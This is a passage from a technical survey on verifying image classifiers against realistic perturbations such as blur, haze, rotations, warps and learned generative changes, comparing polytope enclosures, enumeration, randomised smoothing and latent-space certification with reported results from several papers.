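The blur queries were also hard to settle. The verifier proved 548, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, even with four hours allowed for each. These outcomes add up to 2,011 queries, which matches one count in the paper, but the paper also gives the number as 1,698. A simpler set of queries tested whether the detector's score could fall when the fire became more intense. This change is linear in one parameter, and the verifier settled all 2,011 queries within five minutes each, proving 1,134 and finding counterexamples for 877. The comparison is rough because the two sets of queries test different properties.

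### Listing the images instead

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) do not use polytopes in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. Their program, VeriVis, relies on stored pixels being whole numbers from 0 to 255, so even a continuous change can produce only finitely many different pictures. Brightness has at most 511 relevant settings, from −255 to 255. Contrast has at most 65,536, one for each pair of old and new pixel values. For blur by averaging, VeriVis varies only the kernel size, which must be a whole number, so a picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 298 blurred copies.

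VeriVis runs the classifier on every picture in the list. If all the answers are acceptable, this is a proof for that list, and it doesn't require knowing how the classifier works. Pei and colleagues could therefore check commercial image services from companies such as Google and Amazon. Across twelve kinds of change and fifteen vision systems, VeriVis verified an average of 31.7% of the images.

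Lists of possible pictures soon become too long when changes combine. Brightness and contrast together require up to 33 million pictures, whereas a polytope needs only one more variable. Even a tiny L∞ ball, in which each of 784 pixels can move by one grey level, contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures.

Listing handles rounding correctly, but the line segments do not. When software stores a blurred picture, it rounds each pixel to the nearest grey level, which changes it by up to 1/510. The stored picture is therefore usually slightly off the segment, so a proof on the segment doesn't strictly cover it. Adding a small L∞ ball around every point of the segment would fix this and still give a polytope, but it would again let every pixel vary independently. The uncovered rounding error could matter for networks not trained against noise, since changes of 1/255 were enough to ruin the ordinary bird classifier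 in an earlier section.

### Choosing the strength

None of these researchers set the strength by asking people what they could still recognise. Brückner and Lomuscio try kernel sizes from 3 to 9 and strength limits from 0.2 to 1. At the top of both ranges, a box blur replaces each pixel of a digit 28 pixels wide with the average of 81 pixels. They call this corruption substantial, so a counterexample there may be too blurred for anyone to read. At low strengths, each image is still mostly the original, and people would probably recognise nearly all of them.

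At level 1, the top of Paterson and colleagues' haze scale, the picture is one solid colour. Both of their convolutional traffic-sign networks label that blank picture as the same speed limit, so signs with that limit seem almost immune to haze. A proof covering haze up to level 1 would therefore certify a speed-limit label for a blank picture. Paterson and colleagues do generate pictures at the average haze level where each class fails, so that experts can judge whether such haze is realistic.

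Refaeli and colleagues have a firmer basis for their ranges, which come from manufacturing tolerances and the sensor's operating limits. The ranges describe what the sensor may record, which is sensible for a fire detector but doesn't establish whether a person would find the pictures similar.

A recognition experiment like the one in the previous section could fairly easily set the limit for changes with a single parameter. A lighting field with 16 coefficients is much harder to check, because a box of coefficients has 65,536 corners, and a picture that people recognise at every corner might still become unrecognisable somewhere between them.

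## Can rotations, shifts and warps be enclosed in polytopes?

Rotations, shifts and warps move the contents of the picture, so each pixel of the new image takes its value from somewhere else in the original, whereas blur and lighting change pixels in place. Norm balls handle such movements badly, as the shifted edge example showed. Some sets of moved images are exact unions of polytopes. The others are curved, but polytopes can enclose them closely if we divide the range of movement into enough small parts.

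### Shifts in one direction

When a picture moves by a fraction of a pixel, software has to estimate the brightness between pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels and gives the closer ones more weight. If the picture moves right by a fraction *t* of a pixel, the new value of pixel *i* in a row is

$$x'_i=(1-t)\,x_i+t\,x_{i-1},\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

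This is linear in *t*, so the images form a line segment from the original to a copy shifted by one pixel. Each further pixel of movement adds another segment. For example, the row of four pixels (0, 1, 0, 0) shows a white line on black. As the line moves right by up to two pixels, the image moves along one segment to (0, 0, 1, 0), then along another to (0, 0, 0, 1). One binary variable can choose between the two segments. Shifting a full picture sideways by up to two pixels either way gives four segments, regardless of how many pixels the picture has.

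Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) write in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* that geometric transformations, unlike L∞ balls, do not yield regions defined by linear constraints on the pixels. This is true of most geometric transformations, but sideways shifts and horizontal shears are exceptions. A horizontal shear slides each row sideways in proportion to its height above or below the centre. Each pixel's new value mixes only neighbours from its own row, so it is a piecewise-linear function of the amount of shear. A common test shears a digit by up to 2% in either direction. In a picture 28 pixels high, this moves no row by more than 0.3 of a pixel, so the exact set is two line segments that meet at the original image.

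If only whole-pixel shifts count, one can simply run the classifier on every shifted copy, as VeriVis does with its lists of pictures. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) did this for eight small networks in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, and the average time per image never exceeded 1.4 seconds.

### Shifts in two directions, and rotations

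Suppose a single white pixel on black moves right by a fraction *t* of a pixel and down by a fraction *s*. Its brightness spreads over four pixels:

$$(1-s)(1-t),\qquad (1-s)\,t,\qquad s\,(1-t),\qquad s\,t.$$

These values contain the product of two unknowns, so the set of images is a curved surface, and no finite union of polytopes can match it exactly. But every image on the surface is a weighted average of four copies of the original, each shifted by whole pixels. The smallest convex set that contains the surface is therefore the polytope with those four copies as its corners. For shifts of up to two pixels in every direction, sixteen such polytopes enclose the whole set.

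The enclosure also contains images that no shift produces, such as one with half-bright dots at two diagonally opposite pixels and nothing at the other two. A shifted dot that reaches both diagonal pixels also touches the other two.

Rotation brings in sines and cosines as well. Measured from the centre, the pixel at (*u*, *v*) in a picture rotated by an angle θ takes its value from the position

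$$u'=u\cos\theta+v\sin\theta,\qquad v'=-u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta$$

in the original. Interpolation then multiplies terms that depend on *u*′ by terms that depend on *v*′. As θ grows, each pixel follows its own curve, with a kink whenever its source position crosses a row or column of the original. The images form one curved line through pixel space. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, regard computing this set exactly as intractable. They enclose it in a larger one, as other verifiers do.

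### The average of two rotated digits

A convex enclosure of all rotations has to contain every average of two rotated images. Averaging a digit rotated to the left with the same digit rotated to the right produces an image of both copies overlaid. Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. If a perturbation set for the 3 contains this image, a classifier that labels it an 8 fails verification, even though 8 is the right label for how the image looks.

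Giving the verifier only the rotated images, and not their averages, doesn't avoid the problem for the fast verifiers that most researchers use on larger networks. These verifiers rely on linear relaxation, which replaces the graph of each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if such a verifier shows in a single pass that the classifier is right on a set of images, the same proof holds for the convex hull of the set.

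The margin is the true label's score minus a wrong label's score. Combining the straight lines that bound each ReLU gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin wherever the lines are valid. Suppose this function equals 0.3 at one rotated image and 0.5 at another. It equals 0.4 at their average because it is linear. The lines are valid at the average image too, because each pair is valid over an interval of inputs to its ReLU, and Mohapatra and colleagues show layer by layer that the average image's inputs stay within those intervals. The margin at the average image is therefore at least 0.4.

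So a linear-relaxation verifier cannot prove in one pass that a good classifier labels both rotated 3s correctly, because the same proof would show that the classifier labels the 8 as a 3. The solution is to split the range of angles into parts, as Brückner and Lomuscio did with blur strength. The perturbation set then becomes a union of polytopes, one per part. A MILP could encode the whole union and use binary variables to choose the part, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it because each choice is a separate case. Splitting the range beforehand separates the same cases outside the solver.

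Mohapatra and colleagues found that plain splitting would need about 40,000 parts to give good results for rotation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reduced the computation with implicit splitting, in which the verifier computes the range of each neuron's input for many small slices of a part, merges these ranges, then makes a single pass with one shared set of straight lines. With parts of half a degree and 100 slices in each, they could verify one small MNIST network up to an average of 46.2 degrees, compared with only 0.6 degrees without splitting. A search over a grid of angles found that the network first failed at 51.4 degrees on average, so the proofs came close to the true limit. The gap was much larger for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which they could verify up to 10.7 degrees and which first failed at 30.8.

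Slices cannot fully replace parts, because all the slices in a part share one pass and the theorem still applies to them. In a test on ten digits with ten slices per part, parts of 3 degrees gave no certified rotation, while parts of half a degree gave certified rotations of up to 50 degrees.

### From boxes to slanted lines

Each small part then needs an enclosure. The simplest is a box, which lets every pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values over the part. For the white line that moves two pixels to the right, the last three pixels each range from 0 to 1. The box therefore contains (0, 0, 0, 0), where the line has vanished, and (0, 1, 1, 1), where it is three times as wide.

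Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, keep track of the angle. Their program, DeepG, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit that change linearly with the angle, so the enclosure for pixel *i* is

$$a_i\theta+b_i\;\le\;x'_i\;\le\;c_i\theta+d_i .$$

The angle θ is the same for every pixel, which ties their values together. The enclosure is a polytope with a short lifted description. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, it needs one extra variable and 1,570 inequalities, two for each pixel and two for the range of θ.

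DeepG finds the limits in three steps, which Balunović and colleagues illustrate with one pixel of an MNIST digit as the rotation angle θ goes from 0 to π/4 (45 degrees). DeepG first samples the pixel's value at a few angles: 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7. It then uses linear programming to find the line that lies as close as possible below these samples. This line is 1.07 − 0.90θ, and it touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7 radians.

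Between or beyond the samples, the pixel's true value may still drop below this line. DeepG bounds the largest possible drop using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. It computes the gap between the line and the curve at the middle of an interval, then uses the limit on how fast that gap can change to bound it over the whole interval. It keeps halving the interval with the worst bound until the answer is accurate enough. In the example, the curve falls at most 0.08 below the line, to within a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG therefore lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90θ, which is a valid lower limit at every angle.

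At 0.4 radians, where the pixel's true value is 0.92, the corrected line gives a lower bound of 0.61. A box would have to include 0.44 there, because the pixel reaches that value at another angle. The difference grows when many pixels change together. For shifts of up to two pixels in both directions on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues verified none of the images with boxes and 77% with slanted lines.

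Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tighten the enclosure by using several lines on each side. The lower limit is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines. The enclosure is still a single convex polytope, but with more facets. They use two lines per side in their experiments. With more lines, the enclosure would approach the convex hull of each pixel's curve.

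The gain is largest when the verifier must handle the whole range at once. For a convolutional network and 50 MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, Batten and colleagues verified 20% with single lines and 48% with pairs of lines. They also tested a small two-layer network on sheared digits. Single lines gave proofs for 20% of the images and counterexamples for the other 80%, while pairs gave proofs for 26% and counterexamples for 74%. For three of the 50 images, the tighter enclosure therefore proved that no sheared copy is misclassified. The single-line counterexamples for those three were false alarms caused by the looser enclosure and did not correspond to any sheared digit. A shear in one direction can be described exactly, so a MILP could have avoided these false alarms.

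### Tighter polytopes or more of them?

Three groups report results for the same MNIST test, in which a digit may rotate by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified digits for which each method proved that no such rotation changes the classification. Two of the groups also report results for a CIFAR-10 test that combines rotation of up to 2 degrees with shear of up to 2%.

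| Enclosure | Verifier | Parts for MNIST | MNIST, ±30° | CIFAR-10, ±2° and shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (Balunović and colleagues) | DeepPoly | 10 | 7.1% | 0% |
| One line per side (Balunović and colleagues) | DeepPoly | 10 | 87.8% | 54.2% |
| One line per side (Batten and colleagues) | Venus | 10 | 90.8% | 65.0% |
| Two lines per side (Batten and colleagues) | Venus | 10 | 92.9% | 66.0% |
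| One line per side (Cohen and colleagues) | CROWN or CROWN-IBP | 60 | 100% | not reported |

DeepPoly and CROWN are linear-relaxation methods, and Venus is the verifier that Brückner and Lomuscio used for blur. Replacing boxes with slanted lines helps most, and much of the improvement after that comes from the verifier rather than the polytopes. On CIFAR-10, moving from DeepPoly to Venus with similar lines adds almost 11 percentage points, and doubling the lines adds one more. This comparison is only approximate because the two groups may have used different images. DeepG's 54.2% corresponds to 39 of 72 images, but neither 65.0% nor 66.0% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 72. On MNIST, the difference between one line and two is two digits out of 98.

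The last row of the table comes from Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG that Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA rewrote for graphics processors. Its lines are essentially the same as DeepG's. Both methods verified 86 of the 98 digits with parts of 6 degrees and all 98 with parts of 1 degree. With the smaller parts, DeepG took 211 seconds per image on the researchers' processor, while Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds on a graphics card.

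Batten and colleagues designed their tighter polytopes to avoid splitting, which they consider extremely demanding computationally because each part requires another call to the verifier. For a single rotation angle, however, splitting worked better in the newer results. Using sixty crude polytopes took less time and proved more than using ten refined ones, which took 28 seconds per image. Different hardware explains part of the time difference, but not why using the crude polytopes proved more.

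Splitting works less well as the number of parameters grows. Cutting each range into 60 parts gives 60 polytopes for one parameter, 3,600 for two and nearly 13 million for four. DeepG's weakest MNIST result is for a combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness, where it verified only 34% of the digits. An attack that tried 100 random combinations on each digit found no failures. The network may be robust on most of the remaining 66%, but these results don't establish whether it is.

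An image also counts as verified only if all its parts do. If a verifier failed at random on 1% of parts and each image had 200 parts, it would verify 99% of the parts but only about 13% of the images (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). In practice, failures probably cluster in images that are hard to classify, which narrows the gap, but the success rate can still be high for parts and low for images.

A verifier can often reuse work between neighbouring parts because they lead to similar computations. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) observed that two regions that barely overlap as sets of images can end up one inside the other after a few layers of the network. If the verifier has already proved that the larger region gets the right label, it can stop as soon as the smaller one falls inside it. In tests with geometric changes and with small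 altered patches, up to 95% of the proofs could stop early.

### What else the enclosures contain

An outer approximation of the rotated images is only useful as a perceptual set if the extra images also look like the original. They do when the range of angles is split into small parts. For every image in one of DeepG's enclosures, there is an angle at which each pixel lies between its two bounding lines. The pixels of the digit actually rotated by that angle lie between the same lines, so no pixel can differ between the two images by more than the gap between its lines.

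Balunović and colleagues measured this gap for a combination of rotation and scaling. With 1,000 samples, it averaged 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. This is an average over all pixels, so the gap is probably wider near the strokes of a digit than in the empty background. Even so, the enclosure amounts to the rotated digits plus faint noise, which is very different from the double exposure of two 3s. With 1-degree parts, the double exposures nearly disappear, because a point 14 pixels from the centre moves only a quarter of a pixel within each part.

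The noise affects the classifier much more than it affects a person. DeepG verified 55% of the images when the gap averaged 0.032 and 96.5% when it averaged 0.010. Balunović and colleagues therefore trained networks to resist noise as well as movement. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG could verify 46.5% of the digits for a network trained on shifted copies, 20.2% for one trained against noise, and 77% for one trained both ways.

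The ranges in these tests extend well past the point where people notice a change. In the experiments by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, people could tell a photograph from a copy rotated by 3.6 degrees, so a digit turned by 30 degrees is plainly different, though most people could still read it. Rotating an image also brings in areas where the original has no pixels, which DeepG and its successors usually fill with black. This is harmless on a digit with a black background, but on a photograph it leaves dark wedges in the corners that no camera would produce.

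### Training a network to suit the boxes

Boxes did badly on the networks that Balunović and colleagues tested, but a network can be trained so that boxes are enough. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*. At each training step, they pick a random rotation, take a tiny range of angles around it and enclose the rotated images in a box. They pass the box through the network with interval bound propagation and adjust the network so that even the worst outcome within the bounds tends to give the right label. Over many steps, the random ranges cover the full set of rotations.

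After training, their verifier splits the full range into many small parts and checks a box for each one. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it verified 94.2% of all 10,000 test digits, taking less than a thousandth of a second per digit. It verified 92.6% for the combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness on which DeepG had verified 34%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, Yang and colleagues verified 65 of the 100 images DeepG had used, the same number as DeepG, but their network was more accurate on unaltered pictures (80.5% against 71.2%).

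To match the published CIFAR-10 result, Cohen and colleagues had to run this verifier with parts of 0.0002 degrees, which makes 100,000 boxes for each image. Super-DeepG reached the same percentage on the same network with 1,600 parts in about the same time.

On a network without such training, the box verifier did not catch up with Super-DeepG. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, it stopped improving at 23%, even with ten million parts, while Super-DeepG verified 65% with twenty. The plateau may come from rounding errors, because in exact arithmetic, boxes with enough parts should succeed on any image that the classifier labels correctly by a clear margin at every angle.

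Larger pictures remain difficult with either approach. Yang and colleagues trained two networks for rotations of up to 5 degrees on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The better one labelled 32.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and they could verify 17.4%. Cohen and colleagues verified 18 of 100 pictures for a network that had no geometric training.

### Free-form warps

Rotations and shifts move every pixel by the same rule, while a free-form warp gives each pixel its own small displacement, as when a picture printed on cloth stretches unevenly. Together, these displacements are called a flow field. Handwriting varies in a similar way between writers, so a set of gentle warps might match what people accept as the same digit better than rotations alone would.

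If each displacement can be any vector up to a limit, independently of the others, the set of warped images is exactly a box, because each pixel can take any value that interpolation produces within its reach, whatever values the other pixels take. But few of these images look like stretched versions of the original. For example, a picture might be 28 pixels high, with a black left half and a white right half. If each pixel can take its value from up to one pixel away, the 56 pixels on either side of the edge can be black or white in any combination, which gives 2⁵⁶ different ragged edges.

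A smoothness condition removes the raggedness by requiring that neighbouring pixels have nearly equal displacements. For horizontal displacements *t*, the conditions are

$$|t_i|\le\delta,\qquad |t_i-t_j|\le\gamma\quad\text{for neighbouring pixels } i \text{ and } j.$$

With γ = 0.1, the edge can shift by at most a tenth of a pixel from one row to the next. These conditions are linear, so the allowed flow fields form a polytope. If pixels move only horizontally, each pixel's value is a piecewise-linear function of its own displacement, and the warped images form a finite union of polytopes. If pixels can move both horizontally and vertically, interpolation multiplies the two displacements, so the set of warped images is curved.

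Splitting doesn't help for warps, because a flow field for a 784-pixel digit has 1,568 parameters, and halving the range of each would give 2¹⁵⁶⁸ parts. The verifier has to cover the full range with one enclosure, or at most a few. It can bound each pixel by linear functions of its two displacements, much as DeepG does with the angle, and keep the smoothness conditions as constraints on extra variables. The result is a polytope that a MILP solver can handle. It is necessarily looser than the enclosures for small parts of a rotation, and it gets looser as the limit on the displacements rises.

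### Proofs without polytopes

The set of rotated images has only one parameter, the angle, but testing the classifier at many angles can't rule out failures between them. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that even a million test angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees, and the classifier might fail inside one. A Lipschitz constant for the classifier's margin, which limits how fast the margin can change with the angle, can rule out these failures. Suppose the margin can change by at most 2 per degree, and it is at least 0.6 at test angles spaced half a degree apart. Every angle in the range is within a quarter of a degree of a test angle, so the margin is at least 0.1 throughout and the label stays the same.

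This argument covers exactly the rotated images, so it produces no false alarms from double exposures. It also works for any classifier with a known Lipschitz constant, including ones that are not piecewise linear. However, it is difficult to find a constant that is both proven and small. An estimate from samples does not give a proof, and a constant that is much too large requires test angles that are very close together. The number of tests also multiplies with each additional parameter, as the number of parts did.

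Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead. The smoothed classifier applies many random movements to the picture, asks the original classifier about each result and gives the most common answer. Suppose the random rotations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier is right for a share *p* of them. If the picture itself then turns by an angle θ, the bell curve moves by θ but still overlaps heavily with the old one. The majority stays correct as long as

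$$|\theta|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. For σ = 10 degrees and *p* = 0.98, this guarantees the answer for rotations of up to about 20 degrees.

The formula assumes that turning a picture twice is the same as turning it once by the total angle. With interpolation this is only approximately true, because each rotation blurs the picture slightly. A sound certificate has to allow for the difference. Yang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' transformation-specific smoothing among the methods that apply smoothing to geometric changes. Alfarra (2021) extends smoothing to flow fields in *DeformRS* and describes the method as scaling to large networks and large image datasets, unlike DeepG.

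Smoothing also gives the least certain of these guarantees, because one can only estimate *p* by sampling, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Yang and colleagues consider this inadequate for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. They add that the smoothed classifier may have to run the original network up to 10,000 times for each picture, whereas a network verified with polytopes runs only once. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who relies on it has to use that slower classifier.

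## Can the perturbation set be learned from example images?

Unlike blurs, lighting fields and rotations, falling snow and a new viewpoint have no formulas, but people can photograph these changes. With enough pairs of an original picture and its changed version, one can train a neural network to make similar changes to new pictures. The perturbation set of a picture then consists of every image the network can turn it into.

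### Training a generator on pairs

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines such a set with a generator *g*, which takes the original image *x* and a latent code *z*, a list of numbers that determines the change. For example, one code might add light snow and another fog.

Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder takes both pictures of a pair and outputs a bell curve for each number in the code. The decoder, which is the generator, takes the original and a code drawn from these curves and outputs a picture. The prior takes only the original and outputs its own bell curves, with centres μ(*x*) and widths σ(*x*). Training reduces the squared error between the decoder's output and the changed picture. It also reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's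 curves are from the prior's.

Without the second penalty, the codes for real changes could lie anywhere. With it, they tend to lie near the centre that the prior computes from the original alone. The perturbation set therefore only needs codes near that centre:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x) : \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This is again a norm ball, but of latent codes. A small step in the code can change every pixel in a coordinated way. Wong and Kolter set the radius ε to the largest that any held-out pair requires.

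### Two requirements for a learned set

Wong and Kolter require the set to contain an image close to each real changed image, which they call the necessary subset property. They also require that randomly drawn codes produce the changed image with high probability, which they call sufficient likelihood. The first property matters for attacks and proofs, and the second for generating extra training images.

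They prove that good training leads to both. For the first property, suppose the decoder's average squared error is 0.09 over codes drawn from the encoder's curves, and a ball around the centre of those curves contains 90% of the draws. If every code in that ball had an error above 0.1, the average would exceed 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so at least one code in the ball must have an error of at most 0.1. A small KL divergence means the encoder's curves lie close to the prior's, so this code lies within a limited distance of the prior's centre, and a large enough ε includes it.

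The bound for the second property is much weaker because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. For one of Wong and Kolter's models, the divergence is about 69, which makes the factor larger than 10³⁰. The theorem gives no useful bound for that model, so evidence for the property has to come from measurements.

Neither theorem limits what else the set may contain. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except at one narrow spike. A spike 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base gives an average error below 0.01 but a maximum error of 100. A learned set could likewise contain a small pocket of nonsense images that random sampling would almost never hit. A complete verifier considers every code, so it would find a misclassified image even in such a pocket.

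### Corrupted photographs and changing light

Wong and Kolter first tried learning sets with known formulas. For MNIST digits that they had rotated, resized and moved, the nearest image in the learned set had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random one. Training on just one changed copy per digit gave about the same error. For L∞ noise of radius 0.3, the nearest image was hardly better than a random one (0.25 against 0.32). Rotation, size and position take only a few numbers to describe, whereas noise takes one per pixel, so it is not surprising that the generator reproduced the noise poorly.

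The CIFAR-10 experiment used twelve corruptions, including snow, fog, four kinds of blur and heavy compression, all at the highest severity. A program produces these corruptions, so they stand in for changes that have no formula. The average error of the nearest image was 0.005.

They then trained classifiers in several ways and attacked them by searching the latent ball for misclassified images. Balls of radius 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 cover 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted pictures. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

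| Training | Corrupted pictures, no attack | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Against L∞ noise | 71.2% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On corrupted pictures | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against attacks in the learned set | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The third row has two possible explanations. The learned set may contain realistic corruptions that are harder than the training pictures, or it may contain images that no weather or camera would produce. Wong and Kolter consider the images from their attacks reasonable corruptions, but they did not ask other people to judge them.

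The latent radius is also a poor measure of how strong a change looks. A radius of 5 includes all the compressed and defocused pictures but leaves out the snowy and foggy ones. Reducing the radius therefore removes whole kinds of change instead of making each one milder.

Their other data set contains real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to name the material at each pixel. At the full radius of 17, a network trained against attacks in the learned set labeled 35.4% of the pixels correctly, compared with 27.1% for one trained on the photographs. Some of the attacks at that radius cast dark shadows that hid the objects. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set understates what an attacker can do. But if the set includes even one image whose object is hidden, a verifier can find a counterexample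 there and fail to prove that a good classifier is robust.

They also applied randomised smoothing to the latent code to obtain certificates. On CIFAR-10, their best network had certificates for 39.4% of the images at radius 3.9 and for none at 10.2. These certificates have the same weakness as those for rotation. They cover a corrupted image from outside only if changing an image twice has the same effect as adding the two latent codes, and the training does not ensure this.

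### When is a learned set a union of polytopes?

A decoder made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so if the latent codes fill a box, the decoded images form a finite union of polytopes. The prior network can be of any kind because the original image *x* is fixed, which makes μ(*x*) and σ(*x*) constants.

Wong and Kolter's latent region is an L2 ball, which makes the set curved. The smallest box around the ball is a poor outer approximation. Their lighting model has 256 latent numbers, so the box's corners lie √256 = 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. According to *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018), models of this type can produce garbage when latent values are extreme. The folded polytope of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski would fit the ball far more closely, with a few thousand extra constraints.

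Many decoders also end in a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose the last layer passes *t* and 2*t* to the sigmoids of two pixels. For *t* = 0, 1 and 2, the images are about (0.50, 0.50), (0.73, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.98). These points do not lie on a straight line, and the images trace a smooth curve as *t* varies. A designer could avoid the curve by clipping the values to between 0 and 1 instead, but would have to train the decoder with clipping.

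### Verifying decoder and classifier as one network

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, keep the sigmoid and bound it with straight lines. They feed the decoder's output into the classifier to form a single network whose only input is the latent code. A verifier then checks whether this network gives the right label for every code in the region.

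At first, two lines enclose each sigmoid, one above and one below. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program checks whether the counterexample's values match the true sigmoids. Suppose the input to one sigmoid ranges from 0 to 4. The lower line runs from 0.50 to 0.98 and passes through 0.74 at an input of 2, so the verifier might report a counterexample in which this sigmoid has input 2 and output 0.75. The true output is 0.88, so the counterexample is a false alarm. To rule it out, the program replaces the lower line with two segments that meet at 0.88, then runs the verifier again.

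Each bend adds a case for the verifier to consider, and an MNIST decoder has 784 sigmoids. Wu and colleagues therefore add at most 30 bends in the first round and double that number in each later round. Adding bends to every sigmoid from the start gave worse results within the time limit.

They compared this method with one that encloses each sigmoid with lines once and never refines them. For sheared digits and foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, refinement increased the average radius they could verify by 5% to 13%, depending on the networks. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could verify for each kind of change. Each kind of change has its own generator. The radius δ, measured in widths of the prior's bell curves, limits the latent code.

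| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

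These regions are small. Each code has eight numbers, and the region is presumably a box, because the method needs linear constraints on them. In codes drawn from the prior, all eight numbers fall within δ = 0.1 about once in 600 million draws. This probably understates the coverage, because a shear has only one parameter and some of the eight numbers may barely affect the picture. If only one number mattered, the box would cover about 8% of draws at δ = 0.1 and 38% at δ = 0.5.

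The set may not contain the original image. Wu and colleagues trained the shear generator on digits with shears between 0.2 and 1.0, so it never had an unsheared digit as its target. The centre of the latent region probably corresponds to a moderately sheared digit, so a proof for a small δ covers only digits with roughly that much shear.

The proofs did distinguish between networks with similar test accuracy. Two classifiers trained by different methods scored 78.7% and 79.5% on generated sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 Wu and colleagues could verify 37.0% of the images for one and 73.8% for the other. A classifier trained on changes from the generator reached 86.6%.

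All these classifiers were tiny by current standards. The largest MNIST classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers had only three filters in each convolutional layer.

### Paths between two images

Larger networks can be certified if the latent region is a line segment. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a head and its mirror image, then draw a straight line between the two codes. Decoding the points along this line should give pictures of the head as it turns from one side to the other. They want to prove that a classifier for an attribute such as baldness gives the same output for all of these pictures.

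A ReLU decoder turns the latent line into a chain of segments in pixel space, which is a union of very simple polytopes. The convex hull of the chain is much less useful, because it contains the average of the two end pictures, a double exposure like that of the two rotated 3s. Following the chain exactly can be slow, because every ReLU layer can split segments, so their number can grow exponentially. ApproxLine, the program by Mirman and colleagues, therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which gives an outer approximation that is still not convex. It can handle networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

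ApproxLine can also prove a lower bound on the share of the path where a classifier is right, whereas random sampling only gives an estimate. In an example from the paper, four segments hold 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the latent line. A ReLU layer splits the first and third in half, which makes six segments. ApproxLine encloses the first five in a box and keeps the last one exact. If the classifier is right on the whole box but wrong somewhere on the last segment, it is right on at least 60% of the path.

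### Working with features instead of pixels

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, criticise methods that place a decoder before the classifier. The verifier has to process both networks, which takes a lot of computation. The decoder may also fail to reproduce a change. If its images never show glasses, for example, the verifier may prove that a classifier is robust to glasses when it isn't.

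Their method leaves the decoder out of the proof. They split the classifier into a first part that computes features from the image and a second part that computes the label from those features. They then train an invertible layer that converts features to latent codes. The verifier starts from a set of codes, applies the inverse of this layer to obtain features, and checks the labels that the second part gives. They need the decoder only for training and for turning a counterexample into an image.

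Hanspal and Lomuscio consider three kinds of latent set:

- a segment between the codes of two pictures, such as the same object in two poses
- an interval along one latent number that they have trained to control a single attribute, such as a beard or the viewing angle
- an L∞ ball around the code of one picture, which should contain its common variations.

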